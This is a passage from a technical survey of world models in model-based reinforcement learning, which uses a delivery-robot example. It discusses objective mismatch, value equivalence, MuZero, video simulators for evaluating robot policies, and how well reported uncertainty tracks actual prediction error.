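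Most models will produce smaller reversals than the bound allows. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared the bound with the largest actual reversals for several models of a small environment with three states, using an effective horizon of 10 and policies with a single adjustable probability. One model had δ = 0.81 and a largest reversal of 0.66, against a bound of 8.79. Another was more accurate, with δ = 0.64, but had a largest reversal of 4.35, against a bound of 8.52. So δ alone is a poor predictor of the largest reversal, which depends on whether the errors affect the comparisons that matter for the task.

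The theorem covers only environments with a finite number of states and actions in which the agent can observe the state, a narrower scope than the paper's title suggests. Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave continuous and partially observed environments to later work, and these include most robotics tasks and nearly all tasks with a camera. The condition about open sets also excludes many neural network policies. A network with a thousand parameters that acts in a million states cannot adjust its behaviour in each state separately, so its policies do not form an open set. The gradient argument may still apply to its parameters, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

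The theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but the reversal may be tiny, and training may not find the pair. The optimiser would have to reach the worse policy and select it over the better one, which depends on where it starts and how long it searches. The experiments by Tian and colleagues suggest that this varies a lot, since some of their planners could no longer solve most of the problems they had solved before, while others could still solve them all.

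## How far imagined results depart from real ones

An engineer can compare the delivery robot's model with the real corridor in at least five ways, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Five measures of the gap

One-step error is the distance between the predicted and measured next states, averaged over recorded transitions held out from training. Rollout error is the same distance after many steps in which the model predicts from its own earlier predictions. The error in predicted return is the difference between a policy's return in the model and its return in the environment. Ranking error means that the policy or plan that scores higher in the model is not the better one in reality. Finally, the engineer can let the robot use the model to choose its actions and count the deliveries.

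Suppose each step carries the robot 50 centimetres. A precise model, trained on the engineers' data, predicts that each step will be 1 centimetre too long and treats wet floor as dry. A rough model predicts steps that are 3 centimetres too short, but its data included some wet floor in another building, and it correctly predicts a 30% chance that the robot will spin on the patch.

| Measure | Precise model | Rough model |
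|---|---|---|
| One-step error on dry floor | 1 cm | 3 cm |
| Rollout error after 24 steps on dry floor | 24 cm | 72 cm |
| Error in predicted return, detour | 0 | 0.16 |
| Error in predicted return, straight route | 2.45 | 0.11 |
| Route ranked first | straight (wrong) | detour (right) |
| Deliveries that succeed | 70% | 100% |

In the rough model, the imagined robot moves slowly and reaches the door two steps late on either route. This lowers both predicted returns slightly but does not change which route has the higher one. The precise model does better on the first two measures, which are the ones an engineer can compute from existing data. It also predicts the detour's return exactly, and its error appears only when it is used to predict the straight route.

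An error in return matters if it changes the order of the routes. A small error can do this when two routes are close in value, and even a large error may not.

Counting deliveries measures what the engineer cares about, but the count depends on the planner and luck as well as the model. Replanning at every step hides small drifts in the model's predictions. A robot that spins on 30% of crossings has about a one-in-three chance of making three clean crossings in a row.

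### Objective mismatch

Most agents train their models to reduce one-step error, which is meant to improve their results when they act. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named the problem that training adjusts the model to give the recorded next states a high probability, while the controller uses the model to find actions with a high reward. Because the reward doesn't influence training, it doesn't make the model more accurate where the controller needs it.

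They contrast this with system identification, an older practice in control engineering, in which engineers collect data across the whole range of states and fit one model accurate enough for any task. A reinforcement learning agent gathers most of its data while pursuing one goal, and its model is accurate in some regions and poor in others.

Lambert and colleagues tested how closely accuracy and reward go together in 1,000 models of the cart-pole and 2,400 of the half-cheetah, all trained with PETS, the ensemble planner described earlier. They plotted each model's likelihood (the probability it gives to recorded outcomes) against the reward the planner earned with it, averaged over ten trials. The planner tended to earn more with models that had a higher likelihood on expert trajectories, but there was no clear trend when likelihood was measured on data representing the whole state space.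 Accuracy near the path a good controller follows therefore seems to be a better guide to reward than overall accuracy, although an engineer with a new task does not yet have expert trajectories to test on.

The mismatch also appeared within a single training run. On cart-pole data spread over the whole state space, the reward obtained with networks that output a variance rose and later fell, while their error on held-out data was still slowly falling after 500 passes through the training set. Stopping at the lowest held-out error would therefore have given a worse model for control than stopping earlier.

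"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" describes an attack on a cart-pole model with which the planner earned a reward of 176. An evolutionary algorithm changed only the model's last layer, about 1% of the parameters, to lower the reward, with a large penalty if the likelihood fell. The reward dropped to 98 over five trials, while the likelihood improved slightly. The plans made with the original and altered models looked similar except around one time step. This shows that a model can score well on likelihood and badly on control, even on an easy task. It does not show how often ordinary training produces such a model, since the algorithm was set up to find one.

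Lambert and colleagues also tried a partial remedy, which gives training examples less weight the further they are from an expert trajectory. It improved results with small datasets but made them more variable with large ones. It also requires knowing a good trajectory in advance. Data too close to the ideal path made the planner worse, because a real controller strays from that path and then needs a model that covers nearby states. For the delivery robot, a model trained only on perfect runs along the dry strip would be little help after a passing trolley bumped the robot.

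The problem extends beyond these two tasks. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys several families of proposed solutions and describes the question of how best to learn a model as still unresolved.

### Value equivalence

If accuracy in general is the wrong target, a model could aim to be accurate only about what decisions depend on. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea exact. Planning methods based on values repeatedly apply the Bellman update, which looks one step ahead from state s:

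T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

Here v estimates how much each state is worth, the action a comes from the policy π, and s′ is the next state. A model is value equivalent to the environment, for a given set of policies and set of functions v, if it produces the same updates as the environment for every policy and function in those sets. Its predicted states may be wrong as long as the updates agree.

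Suppose the wet patch throws the robot to the left or right with equal probability, and both positions are worth 7.0. The update is 0.99 × 7.0, or 6.93. A model that predicts the patch always throws the robot to the left gives the same update, so it is adequate for this task. Now suppose the office adds a second delivery door on the left. For deliveries to that door, the left position is worth 8 and the right one 6. The correct update is still 6.93, but the same model gives 7.92.

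Grimm and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Each additional policy or function can only shrink the set of equivalent models, and once there are enough of them, only a perfect model remains. They also bound how fast the set shrinks. With |S| states, |A| actions, m sufficiently different policies and k independent functions, the transition probabilities retain at most

|S| (|S||A| − mk)

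free dimensions. For a corridor with 100 positions and three actions, the probabilities start with 29,700 free dimensions. Agreement for three policies and ten functions leaves at most 27,000, so the model still has a great deal of freedom to be wrong. With 100 functions the bound is zero. The saving is therefore large when an agent has a narrow purpose, and disappears if its model has to serve every purpose.

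Grimm and colleagues also show that ordinary training can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available. If a model is too small to represent everything, maximum likelihood training fits the transitions as well as it can, regardless of which errors affect value. In experiments on two small grid tasks and the cart-pole, they limited the models' capacity and found that models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than those trained by maximum likelihood, especially under the tightest limits. The training data came from agents acting at random, which gives fairly broad coverage of small environments, so the experiments provide little evidence about a gap in the data like the wet patch.

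### MuZero and unfamiliar policies

MuZero is the best-known system that works in this spirit. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) defines it by three learned functions:

representation: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

dynamics: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

prediction: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

MuZero's model consists of three learned functions. The first turns the observations so far into a latent state. The second takes a latent state and an action and outputs a reward and the next latent state. The third takes a latent state and outputs action probabilities and a value. During training, MuZero unrolls the model along a recorded sequence of actions and compares the predicted rewards, action probabilities and values with targets from real experience and from its own search. The loss doesn't require a latent state to match an image or a physical position. With this model, MuZero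 reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi.

But its training loss does not guarantee value equivalence. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved that losses of this family, as normally used, do not always recover the correct model and value function. A loss that compares values can go wrong when outcomes are random. Suppose the robot ends up in a state worth 8 or a state worth 6, with equal probability, and training penalises the squared difference between the value of the imagined state and the value of the real one. A perfect model samples a different state from the real one half the time, for an average penalty of 2. A model that always predicts a state worth 7 has a penalty of 1, although that outcome never occurs. It does get the average value right, which fits Voelcker and colleagues' finding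 that deterministic models can be sufficient for accurate values. They also found that well-calibrated random models still have an advantage.

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested whether MuZero's model can evaluate policies. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the discounted reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions, starting from a state the agent had reached, with the reward those actions actually earned.

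For the agent's own policy, the model was almost exact over short horizons, but its error grew steadily up to the longest horizon used in training, which was ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. When He and colleagues tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two games, the model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits what planning can achieve, because an agent can't use its model to find a better policy if it can't recognise that policy as better.

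In a separate experiment, He and colleagues tested how much MuZero's search depends on guidance from its policy network. The search normally favours actions that the network rates as likely. They gave all actions equal preference instead, and compared the learned model with the real game under the same search. With the learned model, unguided search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout and worked only partly in Cart Pole. With guidance, planning improved on the policy network in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though much less than planning with the real game did, and in Breakout it did not beat the network.

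Besides saving time, guidance keeps the search near familiar actions, where the model is accurate. A delivery robot built this way would probably stay on the dry strip because its policy network rarely proposes anything else, even if its model wrongly rated the wet patch as safe. The experiments have limits. To isolate the model, He and colleagues also replaced MuZero's value estimates at the end of each search path with random rollouts, so their version lacked help that the complete system has. The results also may not carry over to environments with randomness, since the three games are deterministic, or to the many later agents that add further training losses.

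### Errors at a few decisive steps

In *Events, Not Pixels*, Liu and Tang (2026) measured whether errors in imagined returns are spread over the whole rollout or confined to a few steps, using world models that generate images of Atari games. Each test starts from 36 real frames and a recorded sequence of actions. The model imagines the next 60 steps, and the real game runs the same actions for comparison. A separate network, the detector, classifies each pair of consecutive frames by whether the player gained or lost a reward and whether the episode ended. Adding up its outputs, with discounting, gives the imagined return.

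Liu and Tang then replace the imagined frames of selected steps with the real ones and compute the return again. Because the detector has no memory, replacing one step changes the reading of that step only. They express the benefit as the share of the return error that disappears:

R = 1 − (average error after replacement) / (average error before)

If the imagined delivery robot glides over the wet patch and the real one spins, the whole error in that rollout comes from the few frames of the spin. Restoring them would remove it, but restoring frames from the dry part of the corridor would change nothing.

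They compared several ways to choose the steps. One choice was events, the steps at which a reward arrived or an episode ended, together with the steps just before and after. The others replaced equally many steps, chosen at random or because the images there were worst. The main results cover 44 combinations of model and data that passed reliability checks, most of them from three published families of models called DIAMOND, IRIS and Simulus:

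| Steps replaced | Median share of return error removed |
|---|---|
| Events | 70% |
| Random steps | 17% |
| Largest pixel error | 15% |
| Largest error on SSIM, a measure of image structure | 11% |
| Largest error on LPIPS, a learned measure of visual similarity | 15% |

Restoring event steps reduced return error more than restoring random steps in 39 of the 44 cases. Yet the models drew event frames slightly better than other frames, typically with 0.85 times the pixel error. In the game Freeway, restoring an average of 2.8 of the 60 steps removed 69% of DIAMOND's return error, compared with 86% when the detector received only real frames.

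This result arises partly because a return is a sum of rewards, so a missed reward can only be repaired at the step where it belonged. But a model can also predict rewards that never came, and those errors fall at other steps. DIAMOND did this in Boxing, where it imagined an average return of 6.67 when the true average was 2.31. Restoring events removed only 12% of the error, while restoring all the other steps removed 72%. The pattern reversed when Liu and Tang used DIAMOND's own reward predictor instead of their detector, so the diagnosis depends on how one reads rewards from images. By their classification, errors at events dominated in 33 of the 44 cases and errors at other steps in five.

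A simple model that Liu and Tang trained on Freeway reproduced 9% of the rewards at the right step. Allowing a difference of up to eight steps raised this only to 15%, so most of the missed rewards were absent rather than late. A diffusion model trained on the same data reproduced 94% at the right step and cut the return error from 0.60 to 0.15. When trained to make a single deterministic prediction, the same diffusion network still had a lower error than the simple model on all five games they tried, so random sampling was not the reason for the improvement.

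The decisive steps also matter for choosing plans. Liu and Tang ranked eight plans from each of 150 game states. Restoring events improved the ranking in all seven cases that passed their checks, and the typical loss from choosing the top-ranked plan fell from 0.565 to 0.141 on a normalised scale. Random replacement made almost no difference. Engineers can't use this method as a repair, because it needs the real frames that planning is supposed to do without, but it is a more informative test than average image quality. Liu and Tang also cite *World-in-World*, a 2026 study of models in closed-loop use, as evidence that rankings by visual quality and by task success can disagree.

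### When the gap is small

Predicted and real returns sometimes agree well. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) describe a planner that takes five candidate plans from a learned policy and improves each by following the gradient of the predicted return. They combined it with Dreamer and checked for model exploitation on Acrobot Swingup, a simulated task with chaotic dynamics. Predicted and actual returns differed only slightly over three training runs with ten test episodes each.

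They suggest two reasons: the planner looks only 15 steps ahead, which leaves little time for errors to compound, and it replans after every action. The task may also have made the model look more accurate than it is. The agent averaged 147 points out of a possible 1,000, and when there is little reward to predict, a model's absolute error can easily be small. Spieler and Behnke caution that models of other environments may be less accurate.

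Another of their experiments shows that a model's errors depend heavily on which policy it evaluates. On Dog Run, a task in which a simulated dog has to run, they used a strong policy from one agent to test the value estimates of another, TD-MPC2. A version of TD-MPC2 trained without its planner had small errors on its own behaviour. For the stronger policy, it predicted nearly the same value for every episode, and those values were far too low, presumably because its training had never included such high rewards. A version trained with the planner, which explores more, had much smaller errors. The result matches the pattern that He and colleagues found in MuZero, but with a different kind of agent and a harder task.

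### Testing robot policies inside video models

Robotics researchers now use world models to test robot policies. Testing a policy properly takes hundreds of physical trials, and some tests, such as handling broken glass, are too dangerous to run. If a video model can show what the robot's cameras would see after each action, the policy can act inside the video, and a judge can decide whether it completed the task. The errors that matter here are in the success rate, which serves as the return, and in the ranking of policies.

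Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, built an early system of this kind, later named WorldGym. They trained a video model on recordings from many robots and had a vision-language model, GPT-4o, judge success from a sample of the frames. To check the predicted success rates, they ran policies both in the video model and in a conventional software simulator. The policies ranked in the same order in both, but the video model underestimated success for actions like those in its training data and overestimated it for unfamiliar ones.

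That combination is risky because it favours unfamiliar policies over familiar ones. If a familiar policy really succeeds 60% of the time and an unfamiliar one 50%, a model that underestimates the first by 10 points and overestimates the second by 10 would rank the worse policy first. The rankings in the study held despite the bias, but rankings of policies with closer success rates might not.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) ran a larger comparison with physical robots in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. The team adapted the video generator Veo 2 to predict four camera views from a robot's planned movements. They tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, such as putting grapes in a particular compartment of a box. Human judges scored the model's eight-second videos, and the team compared these scores with the results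 of more than 1,600 real trials. The model ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones but were too low.

The team measured ranking errors by the mean maximum rank violation. This is the average, over all policies, of the largest real difference in success rate between a policy and any other that the model ranks in the wrong order relative to it. Suppose three policies really succeed 80%, 60% and 55% of the time, and the model predicts 50%, 30% and 35%. The model swaps the last two, whose real rates differ by 5 points, so the measure is (0 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3, or about 0.03. The measure does not reflect that the predictions are 20 to 30 points too low. It also stays low whenever the policies' real success rates are nearly equal, however badly the model orders them, so it should be read together with the spread of those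 rates.

The Gemini team also changed the scenes. They used an image editor to add toys as distractions, coloured cloths as backgrounds or unfamiliar objects to pick up, then rebuilt the edited scenes in reality. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that distractions would do the least harm and new objects the most. The rank violation was 0.06 and the correlation with real success rates was 0.86, but these figures cover only a handful of conditions. Policies were harder to compare on new objects because they all did badly. The predicted success rates were again too low, whereas Quevedo and colleagues had found overestimates outside the training data. The two results may be compatible, because the Gemini team tested versions of one policy in changed scenes, while Quevedo and colleagues were describing unfamiliar actions.

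With a bias like this, a team can use the video model to choose the best of eight policies but not to decide whether a policy meets a required success rate of, say, 90%. The Gemini team also used the model to search for dangerous behaviour in edited scenes, and reproduced some of that behaviour on real robots. Such a search can reveal hazards, but it can't establish that none remain, because the model may fail to show some of them.

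Contact causes the most typical physical errors. Quevedo and colleagues found that their model reproduced the movements of robot arms very well but had trouble simulating realistic interaction between the arms and objects. The Gemini team also lists contact among the longstanding difficulties of video simulation, along with keeping several camera views consistent. Liu and Tang mention similar faults in a simple game, citing a study of five models of Pong in which balls disappeared or bounced off the paddle in impossible ways. A brief but decisive event, such as a slipped grasp, also has little effect on average image quality.

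The judge that scores the videos also adds errors. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) repeated the WorldGym test for five world models, with three robot policies and 17 tasks, and used Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. The judge saw only the first, middle and last frames of each 40-step video, so it could easily miss an object that vanished and reappeared between them. For each policy, the paper correlates simulated and real success over the 17 tasks, which measures how well the model predicts which tasks are hard. A model could do well on this measure and still fail to predict which of two policies is better.

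*GigaWorld-1* (2026) examined what makes a world model reliable as a simulator, comparing seven models on eight manipulation tasks in more than 324,000 simulated trials. Reliability depended on the training data, how the model represents actions, its memory and the choice of metric. The paper's own model, trained on over 12,000 hours of data, beat strong alternatives by 14.9% on the main measure of agreement.

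These figures measure agreement only for the policies that the researchers tested. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new states or exploits a flaw in the video. In the corridor, a video model could correctly rank ten policies that all follow the dry strip at different speeds, with a correlation close to 1, and still wrongly rank an eleventh policy, which cuts across the wet patch, as the best.

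## Whether reported uncertainty tracks actual error

A world model's errors do less harm if its reported uncertainty shows where they are. Suppose the delivery robot's model reports an uncertainty with every prediction. An engineer could compare it with the error of the next prediction, the distance between the robot's imagined and real positions after many steps, or the chance that the delivery fails.

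These comparisons can give different results. On a scuffed stretch of dry floor, an ensemble might correctly show a few centimetres of uncertainty at each step, although the robot always gets through. If a closed glass door blocks the corridor, the model might accurately predict how the robot will crash into it, with appropriately low uncertainty.

Reported uncertainties can also rank errors correctly but misstate their size. If a model reports uncertainties of 1, 2 and 3 centimetres for steps whose typical errors are 10, 20 and 30 centimetres, the ranking is correct but every value is ten times too small. An agent could use these uncertainties to find the step with the largest typical error, but could not rely on them to stay 5 centimetres away from a wall.

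### Calibration and recalibration

Calibration concerns the size. A calibrated model's 90% intervals contain the truth 90% of the time, and the same holds at every other level. For a measured quantity, Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write this as

P(S′ ≤ F⁻¹(p)) = p for every p between 0 and 1

where S′ is the real next state and F⁻¹(p) is the value below which the model places a probability of p. To test a model, an engineer counts how many held-out outcomes fall below each predicted value and compares that share with p.

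A calibrated model can still be of little use. Suppose a wheel slips on 2% of all steps, always on a painted strip that takes up 4% of the steps. A model that predicts a 2% chance of a slip everywhere is calibrated. A model that predicts 50% on the strip and zero elsewhere is also calibrated, but its predictions are sharper, meaning closer to certainty overall. Malik and colleagues argue that calibration matters more than sharpness when a planner has to trade one for the other.

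Their method for improving calibration does not change the trained model. The agent trains the model on some of its recorded transitions and uses the rest to learn a function that converts the model's predicted probabilities into observed frequencies. If the robot's model predicts each position with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, but its real errors have a standard deviation of 2, its 90% intervals extend 1.64 centimetres to either side and contain only 59% of outcomes. The correction widens them to 3.29 centimetres to either side, which was the original model's 99.9% interval.

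Malik and colleagues tested recalibration on orders of perishable goods, using sales records from a supermarket chain in Ecuador. A dropout network predicted demand for the 100 best-selling products over the next five days, and a planner chose how much to order. Without recalibration, the planner ordered too little. Unmet demand was 5.4% of the units shipped and waste was 1.0%, although the reward penalised both equally. With recalibration, unmet demand fell to 2.8% and waste rose to 2.2%. The total of missing and wasted units fell 18%, from 20,506 to 16,793, though the paper's text gives the improvement as 14%.

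They also added recalibration to a variant of PETS, the ensemble planner. On the half-cheetah task, the recalibrated planner came close to the best known performance after about 180,000 time steps, which they report is half the data the leading method needed. On two other simulated tasks, it did at least as well as the version without recalibration. As in the original PETS experiments, the curves show only the best reward reached so far.

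In a third set of tests, an agent chose among options using optimistic estimates of each option's reward. Recalibration made no difference on artificial data that matched the model's assumptions. On four real datasets, where those assumptions could fail, it raised the average reward, although one of the gains was within the margin of error.

Malik and colleagues prove that a calibrated model gives the correct average value of a policy in a finite environment. The average is over the states the policy visits, so the model must be calibrated on those states as well as on its training data. The delivery robot's set-aside transitions come from the same drives as the rest and include no wet floor. A correction learned from them could make the model perfectly calibrated on dry floor while it still assigns a high probability to a clean crossing of wet floor. Malik and colleagues also acknowledge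 that an uncalibrated model can work well if it ranks the actions correctly.

### One-step error in state-predicting ensembles

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) tested whether ensembles report higher uncertainty for predictions with larger errors. They compared six ways of calculating a single uncertainty value from an ensemble's output, using the half-cheetah and the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They calculated the squared error of every prediction by comparing it with the true next state from the simulator.

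In the first test, they trained an ensemble on data from one policy and tested it on data from others. The second test was harder. They trained policies inside the model without any safeguard, kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most, and used these to generate imagined rollouts. At each step, they loaded the imagined state and action into the simulator and compared the two next states. The figures below are rank correlations, where 1 means that uncertainty and error put the steps in the same order and 0 means that they are unrelated:

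| Measure of uncertainty | Half-cheetah, other data | Hopper, other data | Half-cheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total standard deviation of the ensemble | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Largest difference between two members | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Largest variance output by any member | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Variance of the members' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
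| Divergence of one member from the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The sixth measure, the ensemble's total variance, did about as well as the standard deviation. The first three rows show that simple measures can rank one-step errors fairly well. The simulators are deterministic, so the third row suggests that the variance output reflected some of the networks' fitting errors, as it may have done in PETS.

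On the half-cheetah, all three simple measures ranked errors less well for the exploiting policies. Those policies are the more important test, because an agent most needs a warning when its policy exploits a flaw in the model. Lu and colleagues also found that the best number of ensemble members depended on the robot, the data and the measure.

The errors often came in spikes, so Lu and colleagues also tested whether the measures could flag them. When spikes were defined as the worst 10% of errors, the standard deviation was higher at a random spike than at a random ordinary step 90% of the time. For the worst 1%, this rose to 93%, but the average precision was only 0.25, so roughly three in four alarms would have been false.

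The same measures were worse at identifying states far from the training data, with the 90% figure falling to 79%. An ensemble can report low uncertainty about an unfamiliar state and still predict it accurately. For example, the delivery robot's model might predict the robot's movements well in a new corridor with the same flooring. Low uncertainty is useful in that case, because a rule that kept the robot close to its recorded data would needlessly exclude the corridor.

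### From single steps to rollouts

Lu and colleagues measure only the new error at each step of a rollout, because their test always restarts the simulator from the imagined state. They note that errors along a rollout "do not necessarily accumulate" and that the model can recover from a spike. But if one bad prediction puts the imagined robot half a metre off course and every later prediction is perfect, the measured error returns to zero while the imagined robot is still half a metre off.

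An uncertainty estimate for a whole rollout has to account for how errors at different steps are related, because they can cancel or add up. Good one-step estimates are therefore not enough on their own. *CondUQ* (2026) addresses this by training a separate predictor on the errors of five consecutive steps together. Its test used the LeWM world model on a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped object. Errors in the object's predicted orientation were positively correlated across steps, and their variance was larger at later steps.

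A world model's reported uncertainty can be far too small over long rollouts. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) reproduced a robotic world model and compared its average error over 368 steps with the standard deviation it predicted for noise. In all four versions tested, the error was between ten and ten thousand times the predicted standard deviation. The comparison used only four trajectories, and the method under study discards this noise estimate, but anyone who read the estimate as a margin of error would greatly underestimate the model's error.

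### Biased dreams

Uncertainty estimates can also rank errors in the wrong order. Berger and colleagues tested whether disagreement within a latent ensemble shows how far a rollout has strayed from the environment's actual behavior. They trained Dreamer-style agents, with five random seeds each, on four simulated tasks: swinging up a cart-pole, hopping, and running with two different bodies. They used both Gaussian and categorical latent states and measured disagreement with the five-network ensemble described earlier.

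Because a latent state has no physical units, they trained an extra decoder to read the robot's body position from it. They then ran the imagined actions in the simulator from the same starting state and measured how far the decoded body positions differed from the simulated ones.

For each trained agent, the researchers selected ten familiar and ten unfamiliar starting states and generated ten 50-step rollouts from each state. When the model received a new image at every step, its predictions stayed accurate from familiar starts and improved from unfamiliar ones as images came in. Without images, the error grew from both kinds of start, but disagreement did not. Disagreement stayed low from familiar starts, and from unfamiliar starts it began high but quickly fell to the same level.

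Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect, in which imagined rollouts drift back to parts of the latent space that the training data covers well. In the corridor, the first imagined step onto the wet patch might produce high disagreement. A few steps later, the imagined robot could be back on dry floor and heading for the door. All five networks agree there because they have no record of how it got there, even though the real robot may still be spinning on the patch.

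The evidence for the attractor is qualitative. Berger and colleagues reduced the latent states to two dimensions, drew arrows for the average direction of movement, and laid selected rollouts over them. The rollouts from unfamiliar starts joined the main flow. The researchers also drew this kind of plot for a state-predicting ensemble on the half-cheetah, and the ensemble's predictions became unstable instead. A two-dimensional plot can leave out a lot of information, and this ensemble was the only state-predicting model they examined. They describe these results as observations rather than definitive findings.

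The measured gap between disagreement and error is firmer evidence, though the choice of starting states complicates it. Berger and colleagues classified states as unfamiliar based on their disagreement. If a state is chosen for its extreme disagreement, the next states will usually show less, even without an attractor. The familiar starts do not have this problem. They had the lowest disagreement, so one would expect it to rise afterwards, but it stayed low while the error grew.

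The imagined rollouts also overestimated rewards. Berger and colleagues started from 1,000 random states per trained agent and compared the predicted reward at each step with the simulator's reward for the same actions. The predictions were accurate when the model received images and consistently too high when it did not. The researchers suggest that the best-covered regions are those where the agent performs well, so a rollout that drifts towards them also drifts towards high rewards. Ordinary model exploitation could also contribute, because the policy learned inside the model. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

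If the attractor is real, a better measure of disagreement would not be enough, because the rollout ends up in states similar to those the model was trained on. Berger and colleagues suspect that the cause is how such models learn their latent states. One partial remedy is to carry earlier uncertainty forward, as the Lucid World Model does by multiplying trust values along the rollout.

### Predicting hallucinations in a video model

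Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, reached a more optimistic conclusion with a different kind of model, a video world model with 350 million parameters based on the fourth Dreamer agent. They trained it on 200 simulated tasks, from robot arms to arcade games. They define a hallucination as a prediction that looks plausible but departs from the real dynamics, and they distinguish three kinds.

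In a perceptual hallucination, the model misrepresents the scene before it predicts anything. For example, it may redraw an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from its training data. The delivery robot's model would make this error if it encoded the wet patch as dry floor.

An action-marginalised hallucination is a predicted future that hardly depends on the action, so the imagined robot rolls forward even when it is commanded to brake. To detect this, Hansen and Wang shuffled the actions between examples. If the prediction error rose by less than about 10%, they counted the model as ignoring actions.

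A scene-diverging hallucination is a physically impossible event during a rollout, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

Hansen and Wang propose three predictors of these failures, none of which requires labels or extra training:

u_r = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖

u_f = average of ‖x̂ₖ₊₁ − x̂ₖ‖ over the later denoising steps

u_s = variance of ẑ across several noise samples

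ẑ is the predicted next latent state. The first predictor decodes ẑ into an image, encodes it back, and measures how much it changed. A garbled scene tends to come back changed. The model produces ẑ by removing noise in several steps, and x̂ₖ is its estimate at step k of the final result. The second predictor measures how much this estimate changes during the second half of the steps. The third repeats the prediction from different starting noise and measures the spread of the results.

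All three rise when a lot is moving in the scene, even if the prediction is good. Hansen and Wang therefore divide each by m, the typical change in the latent state from one frame to the next. Suppose a predictor outputs 0.6 in a task where m is 0.6, and 0.3 in a slower task where m is 0.1. Dividing by m gives 1 and 3, so the slower task now has the higher score.

Each corrected predictor had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with rollout quality on 9,000 held-out 24-frame sequences from the training tasks, so higher scores tended to go with worse rollouts. Quality was measured as how much closer the predicted images were to the real ones than a baseline that repeats the last frame. The first predictor's average score also rose from 1.3 on ten training tasks, where the model beat the baseline by 3.0 decibels, to 3.9 on ten unseen tasks, where the model did 12.4 decibels worse than the baseline.

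Some of this success may come from motion alone. Hansen and Wang tested how well the predictors identify tasks on which the model fails to beat the baseline. The three predictors scored 0.92, 0.94 and 0.93, where 0.5 is chance, but m alone scored 0.93. The baseline, which repeats the last frame, is hard to beat when little moves. Dividing by m also raises the predictors' values on slow tasks, so both the predictors and the failures they predict depend on motion. The predictors have a clearer advantage in identifying ignored actions, scoring 0.87 to 0.89 against 0.80 for m.

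Hansen and Wang attribute all three kinds of hallucination to poor coverage, and also use the predictors to guide data collection.

### When disagreement does not indicate danger

An agent may use its model's uncertainty as a safety signal, on the assumption that uncertain plans are dangerous. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026), a workshop paper by a different Wang, tested this assumption on a small simulated task. A robot crosses a 10-by-10-metre arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, which it observes through lidar, measuring distances with laser beams. At every step, a planner compares 50 candidate plans, each ten steps long.

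Wang first checked whether more accurate models led to better planning. Each row covers 200 episodes:

| Model | Squared error ten steps ahead | Average reward | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent model of the kind Dreamer uses | 0.72 | −1.97 | 12% |
| Three-member ensemble | 0.90 | −4.49 | 38% |
| Physics formula with learned correction | 1.18 | −2.54 | 18% |
| Single network without physics | 1.47 | −2.15 | 14% |

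The most accurate model had half the error of the least accurate one but earned almost the same reward. The ensemble had the second-lowest error and by far the worst results. Statistical tests supported the conclusion that the other three models differ by less than one unit of reward, though that margin is about a quarter of the usual range. Training the single network on 400 episodes instead of 25 cut its error by a factor of 3.4 but raised its reward only from −2.27 to −2.13.

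Wang attributes this to errors that all candidate plans share. If a model underestimates the cost of every plan by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, however large the error is.

In the second experiment, Wang kept the model and planner fixed and added a risk term to the cost of each plan, with a weight that controls its influence. The table shows the share of 200 episodes that ended in a collision:

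| Risk term | Weight 0 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Collision predictor trained on past crashes | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Predicted time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Smallest lidar distance | 26% | 4% | 1% |

Penalising uncertainty seems to have made the robot less safe. Wang's explanation is that the model predicts the robot's surroundings well near obstacles it has already observed, so uncertainty is low there and higher in open areas with little data. A planner that avoids uncertainty therefore chooses narrow gaps over open space. Across about 50,000 states, the correlation between uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11, and near moving obstacles it was −0.06.

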